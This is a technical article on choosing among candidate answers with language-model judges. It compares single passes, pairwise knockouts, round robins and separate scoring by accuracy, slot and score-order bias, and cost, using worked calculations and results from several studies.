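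Suppose a judge would pick the better of two candidates 70% of the time without slot bias, but picks the first slot 90% of the time when the candidates are equal. If the two influences add up in the log-odds, the results are as follows:

| Rule for the match | Better candidate wins |
|---|---|
| One call, better candidate always first | 95% |
| One call, better candidate always second | 21% |
| One call, random slots | 58% |
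| Both orders, coin toss if the verdicts disagree | 58% |

If the better candidate wins with probability a when shown first and b when shown second, two independent verdicts, one in each order, both choose it with probability ab and disagree with probability a + b − 2ab. If a coin flip settles each disagreement, the better candidate wins with probability ab + (a + b − 2ab)/2 = (a + b)/2, the same as with a single verdict in a random order.

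The second call reveals the disagreement, which helps only if the software uses it. If five such prompts vote independently on each match, the better candidate wins 65% of the time when every disagreement is settled by a coin toss, but 76% when a disagreement counts as an abstention and the other prompts decide. The gain from abstaining will be smaller in practice because prompts to the same model share many of their errors. Guan and Du describe their own rule as a random choice in the method section but as discarding the verdict in an appendix.

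Neither remedy restores the accuracy lost to the bias. If the better candidate has a 70% chance of winning each match, it has a 34% chance of winning three in a row. At 58% per match, that chance falls to 20%. For typed decision models, averaging the probabilities from both orders removes the slot bias completely, but it changed accuracy by only −0.2 to +3.8 points in tests by Lukassen and colleagues.

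Random seeding draws the bracket by lot, so list order doesn't determine who meets whom, although a single decision still depends on the draw. In winner-stays, even with a random order of entry, the last entrant wins the tournament half the time among equal candidates, so the result depends largely on chance. Software should also break ties at random. All of this assumes two candidates per match, because larger groups bring back the position effects of lists.

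### When a knockout finds the right answer

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* that the failure rate of a knockout tournament can fall to zero as computation grows. They assume that the model sometimes generates a correct solution and that it picks a correct solution over an incorrect one more often than a random guess would.

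A short calculation shows why this works. Suppose the model generates a correct solution with probability g, and each match takes the majority of K independent verdicts, each right with probability p. By Hoeffding's inequality, a correct solution loses to an incorrect one with probability at most e^(−2K(p − ½)²). It has to survive log₂ n rounds, so the whole procedure fails with probability at most

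(1 − g)ⁿ + log₂ n × e^(−2K(p − ½)²)

The first term shrinks with more candidates and the second with more verdicts per match.

Fixed slots can break the assumption about p. The judge in the last table picks the better candidate only 21% of the time when it appears second, so extra verdicts in that order make the wrong result more likely. Using both orders equally raises p to 58%, which satisfies the assumption again, but the match then needs many more verdicts than it would with a higher p. To keep the second term below 5% for eight candidates, the formula requires 320 verdicts per match at 58%, compared with 52 at 70%.

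Balanced slots don't help when a judge prefers a particular wrong solution in both orders. Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, which scores each candidate by its average win rate against several opponents and doesn't drop it after one loss. They prove a similar result for the league under more robust assumptions. The correct solution can still win a league if the judge persistently gets one rival wrong, as long as it beats most of the others. This may partly explain why the round robin did best on the chess problems.

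### Adding a position term

A developer who has many comparisons can estimate the slot bias and correct for it. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate a strength s and sets the probability that A beats B to

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal strengths give 50%. With a position term β, the probability that A wins from the first slot becomes

P(A beats B, A first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + β)))

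When A is second, β has the opposite sign. Suppose A wins 69% of the time from the first slot and 50% from the second. The log-odds are 0.80 and 0. Half their sum, 0.40, is the difference in strength, so A would win 60% of the time without slot bias. Half their difference is β, which is also 0.40, so the judge picks the candidate in the first slot 60% of the time when the two are equally strong.

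Zhang and colleagues prove that this separation works in a version of the model that also allows ties, and that with only one pair, it requires results from both orders. With results from only the first order, the 69% could be due to a much better candidate or a strong preference for the first slot.

The term also changes how much each win counts, whereas a plain count gives every win the same weight. With the judge that picks the first slot 90% of the time between equals, the better candidate in a pair is 4.5 times as likely to win from the second slot as the worse one would be, but only 1.2 times as likely to win from the first.

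Liu and colleagues propose a model in which each judge has its own position term and its own sensitivity, which is how strongly it responds to differences in quality. They tested the position term on 65,208 verdicts from four datasets, and adding it reduced the error in predicting verdicts on new questions by 14–23%. On MT-Bench, adding the term moved GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 to first place, which matched the ranking from human votes.

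They also show that balancing the orders keeps position bias from favoring either candidate overall, but makes a judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. For candidates of nearly equal quality, the apparent sensitivity shrinks by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices when the candidates are equal. A judge that picks the first of two equal candidates 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so it appears only 36% as sensitive as it is. A developer who combines several judges and drops those with low apparent sensitivity may therefore drop the wrong ones. In one dataset, including the position term moved Mixtral-8x7B from 19th to 15th of 20 judges, out of the bottom three.

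In best-of-n selection, one question with eight candidates has too few matches to estimate the position term β well, so a developer has to estimate it from many earlier questions. This works only if the bias stays the same. GPT-5-mini picked the first slot 35% of the time for one generator's solutions to the HMMT problems and 68% of the time for another's, so a correction learned from the first generator would make the bias worse for the second. A position term also can't help when a judge picks the first slot more than 99% of the time, because almost none of its verdicts depend on the candidates.

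## Does a single pass or a tournament choose better for the same cost?

The evidence doesn't show that pairwise tournaments choose better than judging larger groups in one prompt at the same cost. In the most direct test, judging in groups of two and in groups of sixteen worked equally well, and the larger groups needed far fewer calls. Scoring each candidate alone sometimes beats both, mainly when the judge has a marking scheme or is a strong model.

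### What each format costs

Suppose there are eight candidates of L tokens each. A single pass reads 8L tokens. Judging a match in both orders means reading two candidates twice, which is 4L tokens. A knockout has seven matches and so reads 28L tokens, while a round robin has 28 matches and reads 112L.

The tokens a judge writes while reasoning can cost more than the tokens it reads. The last column shows the total cost as a multiple of the price of reading 1,000 tokens. It assumes that each candidate has 1,000 tokens, that the judge writes 2,000 tokens in every call, and that a written token costs five times as much as a read one.

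| Format | Calls | Candidate tokens read | Steps in sequence | Cost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 1 | 8L | 1 | 18 |
| Each candidate scored alone | 8 | 8L | 1 | 88 |
| Five shuffled passes | 5 | 40L | 1 | 90 |
| Knockout, both orders | 14 | 28L | 3 | 168 |
| Round robin, both orders | 56 | 112L | 1 | 672 |

The judge reads less in the knockout than in five shuffled passes, but the knockout costs nearly twice as much because the judge reasons 14 times instead of five. If the judge wrote four times as much about eight candidates as about two, the costs would be proportional to the reading column and the knockout would be cheaper. Most judges probably fall in between. Every call also repeats the question and the instructions, which adds to the cost of formats with many calls.

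For n candidates of L tokens each, a knockout that judges every pair in both orders reads 4(n − 1)L tokens, slightly less than four single passes over the full list. A fair comparison is therefore between a knockout and a vote over three or four shuffled passes. In the PCFJudge experiment, three orders gave GPT-5.4 the same gain as seven calls. A round robin in both orders reads the equivalent of 2(n − 1) passes, or 14 passes for eight candidates.

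A knockout also needs the judge to be much more reliable on each call, because the best candidate has to win three matches in a row. If the matches are independent, the best candidate must win each one 84% of the time for the knockout to equal a single pass that finds it 60% of the time, and 93% of the time to equal one that finds it 80% of the time.

### Groups of two and groups of sixteen

*GenSelect* compared group sizes on 256 competition mathematics problems. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote 64 solutions to each problem and then judged summaries of them in a knockout tournament. It picked one winner from each group, and the winners formed new groups until one solution was left. With groups of 16, this took five calls per problem, four to reduce the 64 solutions to four and one to pick the winner.

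| Group size | Calls | Rounds | Summaries read | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote over eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 6 | 126 | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 21 | 3 | 84 | 72.6% | 73.0% |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 72 | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| 16 | 5 | 2 | 68 | 72.1% | 73.4% |

The largest difference in a single run is half a point, or about one problem. Larger groups are harder to judge, but a solution has to survive fewer rounds. A solution that wins 95% of its pairwise matches survives six rounds 74% of the time. With groups of eight, there are only two rounds, so it can do as well by winning each round 86% of the time. The flat results suggest these two effects roughly cancelled out for this judge.

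A test on 256 problems could miss a true difference of two or three points. QwQ's solutions were also right 60% of the time on average, so a tournament could often eliminate one correct solution and still pick another. At least one of the 64 solutions was correct for 85.2% of the problems, so with every group size, the judge picked a wrong solution on many problems where a correct one was available.

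The table also shows that eight runs with groups of 16 score 73.4% using 40 calls, while one pairwise knockout scores 72.1% using 63. The eight runs read about four times as many summaries, so they use less compute only if reasoning accounts for most of it. The difference in score is about three problems, too few to show that the larger groups are better.

For its final results, *GenSelect* shuffled the 64 solutions before each of 32 runs with groups of eight, then took the most common final answer. Each shuffle changes which solutions are compared with each other and the order in which the judge reads them. QwQ scored 73.0%, no better than with eight runs. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, scored 87.1%, compared with 84.0% for a majority vote over its 64 solutions. The vote counts final answers, so votes for different solutions that reach the same number are added together. Essays have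 no common final answer, so a developer would have to count votes for each candidate separately.

DeepSeek also reached 87.1% with only 16 solutions and 16 selection runs. Adding the other 48 solutions and the extra round did not improve its accuracy, although QwQ did about a point better with the larger pool. Using the same number of calls to generate 32 solutions and take a majority vote gave DeepSeek 84.4%. With only four solutions, selection was no better than generating more solutions.

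### When the candidates no longer fit in one prompt

In *AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025) describe the system that won a mathematics competition for AI models. To choose among many solutions, their judge saw 16 of them in each run, and a vote across eight runs decided the answer. An earlier version of this method became unstable with more than 32 solutions. They attribute the instability to the solutions no longer fitting into a single prompt.

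The sampling makes this worse. If only one of 64 solutions is correct and each run draws 16 at random, the correct one appears in only two of the eight runs on average, and in none of them 10% of the time. It could then lose the vote even with a perfect judge. A many-way knockout avoids this because the judge reads every solution at least once.

Moshkov and colleagues also found that the judge's reasoning could be as long as the solutions it compared. They trained their models to write only a comparison of at most 2,048 tokens, which lowered accuracy by 1–2% in early experiments. The winning entry still left out the selection step because of the competition's time limit.

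Using a smaller judge also saves money. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models by rewarding them for picking a correct solution from a list of 2 to 16. The table shows accuracy when different judges chose among solutions written by the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model. The last column shows the share of problems with at least one correct solution among eight.

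| Test | 1.7B judge, untrained | 1.7B judge, trained | 8B judge, untrained | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 48.8% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 70.0% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 38.3% | 54.2% | 55.4% | 60.0% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 26.7% | 36.3% | 38.8% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.7% | 36.8% | 41.2% | 45.6% |

In mathematics, the trained judge nearly matched an untrained one almost five times its size. It also did well when choosing among solutions by stronger models, although its training lists contained no such solutions. The gain in programming was much smaller. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest this is partly because a faulty program can pass a limited set of tests, which makes tests a less reliable training signal. They measured only accuracy, so a trained selector may still be sensitive to order.

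### Fewer candidates at a time or longer lists

A judge who sees two solutions side by side can catch an error they would miss in either one alone. Guan and Du show two solutions to a counting problem that differ mainly in whether they count rotations separately, which makes the omission easy to spot.

*V_1* (2026) measured this advantage in software repair. A model that compared its own proposed fixes in pairs resolved 33.3% of the issues, while one that scored each fix separately resolved 28.3%. Taking the first fix without judging resolved 26.3%. Pairwise comparison also did better in tests that gave both methods the same number of calls. These results support comparing pairs over scoring candidates separately, but they don't show that comparing pairs works better than comparing a longer list.

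Developers can reduce the cost of pairwise judging by skipping most of the comparisons. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) first compares the candidates in a ring, where each can appear first once and second once to offset slot bias. It then uses the remaining calls to compare candidates with the leaders. With 16 candidates, the ring takes 16 comparisons, and comparing two leaders with each other and with every other candidate takes at most 29 more. The total is at most 45, compared with 120 for a full round robin.

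If a judge ranks ten texts in one call, the ranking implies a result for all 45 pairs. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated a judge that ordered 1,000 texts by how biased their language was. They counted a list of ten as five pairwise calls because it contains five times as much text as a pair.

| Method | Calls | Cost in pairwise calls | Pairs compared | Correlation with the true order |
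|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds of lists of ten | 300 | 1,500 | 13,500 | 0.93 |
| 24 rounds of pairs | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0.92 |

In the simulation, lists generally did worse than direct pairwise comparisons for the same number of compared pairs, but they cost so much less per pair that they did better for the same total cost. The simulated judge made random errors and consistently misjudged some texts, but it had no position bias, which is the problem that most affects long lists.

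Haak and Schaer then had GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model, sort 3,673 real news sentences into biased and unbiased. It classified 78.4% of them correctly after three rounds of lists and 79.6% after 24 rounds of pairs. With a real judge, then, lists were almost as accurate as pairs and cost much less. But single sentences fit easily into a list, and sorting them doesn't require finding the best one, so a judge that does this well could still often pick the wrong winner among eight long answers.

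### Scoring each candidate alone

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found that scoring each proof separately chose better proofs than either a knockout or a round-robin tournament at every list length up to 16. OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and human experts scored all 464 proofs from 0 to 7. The scoring system, ProofGrader, took the median of five o3 scores for each proof. The proofs it chose averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible choice and 2.48 for a judge that only marked proofs right or wrong.

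ProofGrader also had a correct solution and a marking scheme for every problem. On a separate set of 435 proofs, o3's average error was 0.96 points with this material and 1.68 without it. Without it, o3 overrated weak proofs the most. A separate scorer without this material also chose much worse proofs. Ma and colleagues don't say whether the tournament judges had the same material, so ProofGrader's advantage may come from better information rather than the format.

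The comparison also didn't give both methods the same number of calls. Ma and colleagues describe pairwise selection as much more expensive, but scoring each of 16 proofs five times takes 80 calls. A round robin that judges each pair in one order takes 120, while a single knockout takes only 15, or 30 if each pair is judged in both orders.

The result is still useful where developers have marking schemes, such as when selecting training data from problems with known solutions. A marking scheme gives the judge the same standard in every call, so it needs to see the other candidates less. But a user who asks a new question usually has no correct solution to supply.

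### Does scoring alone escape order effects?

Pointwise scoring removes the order of the candidates, but the judge's prompt still lists the possible scores in some order. Xu and colleagues tested six open models that rated answers on five-point marking schemes. They ranked four candidates per prompt in two ways, using ratings from a fixed order of the scores or ratings averaged over ten balanced orders. The two methods gave different top candidates on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the model and dataset.

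The direction of the bias depended on the model. Xu and colleagues balanced the positions, so an unbiased judge would have picked each one 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first-listed score 27.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B picked the last-listed score 31.4% of the time.

The judge sees the scores listed in the same order for every candidate, so unlike position bias in a list of candidates, this order doesn't favour the candidate generated first. It can still change the winner because it affects some candidates more than others. If the judge favours the last-listed score and 5 comes last, a borderline answer may get a 5 instead of a 4, while an answer that clearly deserves a 4 keeps its score.

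The order of the criteria also affects the scores when a judge rates several qualities in one call. Xu and colleagues found a significant effect in 58 of 60 tests. In the largest case, moving a criterion within the prompt changed its average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

Telling the judges to ignore the order of the scores had almost no effect. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with people. Three orders gave 70% of that improvement and five gave 87%, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8%. Scoring eight candidates in three orders takes 24 calls and 24L tokens, almost as many tokens as a knockout in both orders. Separate scoring therefore loses much of its compute advantage if the judge needs this correction.

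### Good agreement and poor choices

A judge's scores can correlate well with the reference scores across a whole dataset even when it chooses poorly among the answers to each question. For example, suppose the four answers to an easy question have reference scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, and the four answers to a hard question have 0.36, 0.34, 0.32 and 0.30. A judge that gives 85 to every easy-question answer and 35 to every hard-question answer has a correlation above 0.99 with the reference scores, but it can only guess which answer to each question is best because it scores them all the same.

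Landesberg found this problem in GPT-5's scores on 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The overall correlation with the reference scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. The measure that matters for selection is recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain, on a scale where a random judge scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the test, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the good answers apart.

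Stronger judges did much better. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69.4% of the gain, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 18.6%. Landesberg estimates that recovering half the gain on this dataset requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42. In a pilot where all four answers came from one model, as in ordinary best-of-n selection, the judge recovered only 2.2% of the gain despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had just 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

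Landesberg's tests of pairwise judging point in opposite directions. On the 7,000 separate pairs where direct comparison cut GPT-5's ties, it also raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when two judges had to pick the best of four answers, separate scores beat a round robin:

| Judge | Separate scores | Full round robin | Partial round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
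| GPT-5, 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The full round robin used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring. The partial one compared only four of the six pairs, to match the token use of separate scoring. With both judges, it did slightly better than the full version, which suggests that chance had a large effect in these small samples. The full round robin also judged each pair only once, in one order, so slot bias may have contributed to its poor result.

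The 7,000 pairs were an easier test because 500 of them included a deliberately bad answer and each decision involved only two candidates. These results show that an advantage on separate pairs may not hold for a list of four, but they don't establish which format is better.

### Choosing a format

If software can check the answers, it should do so before any judge compares them. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (2026) describes Reasoning Arena, a training method that applies a rule-based checker first and uses tournaments only where the checker gives no signal. When the correct answer to a mathematics problem is unknown, software can still reduce the number of comparisons by grouping solutions with the same final answer. If eight solutions reach two different answers, the judge can compare one solution from each group, in both orders.

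For up to about 16 short candidates, three or four shuffled passes are a good starting point. The judge reads about as much text as in a pairwise knockout that runs each match in both orders, but in fewer calls. With more candidates, a knockout that compares several at a time keeps each prompt manageable. Drawing the groups at random and shuffling the candidates within each group prevents the original order from favouring any candidate.

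When candidates are long, reading makes up more of the cost, which favours smaller comparisons. With eight reports of 10,000 tokens each, the judge reads 80,000 tokens in a single pass but only 20,000 to compare a pair. A knockout that runs each match in both orders requires 280,000 tokens of reading, compared with 400,000 for five shuffled passes. Scoring each report separately costs even less and makes most sense when the judge has a detailed marking scheme.

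If the candidates are close in quality, coarse scores often tie and the judge needs to compare them directly. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used a language model's judgements as a training reward and found that extra comparisons helped mainly on hard prompts. On easier prompts, the benefit mostly levelled off once the judge compared pairs.

A developer can therefore reserve the extra calls for close decisions. A judge that scores eight candidates once and then compares the top two in both orders reads 8L + 4L = 12L tokens, less than half as many as in a knockout. If more than two candidates tie for first place, the judge can compare all of them in a few shuffled lists. Landesberg simulated a similar method that rescored only the top two of four candidates, and only when their scores were close. This raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt.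 Scoring every candidate five times took 20 calls and reached 51.4%.

When the user is waiting, the number of consecutive rounds of judging matters more than the number of calls. The calls for shuffled passes, separate scores or a round robin can all run at once, in a single round, while a knockout among eight candidates takes three rounds. The delay adds up for agents like those in *Mid-Harness* (2026), which choose among several possible actions at every step. Over a 50-step task, a knockout among eight at each step would take 150 rounds, compared with 50 for any format that runs in parallel.
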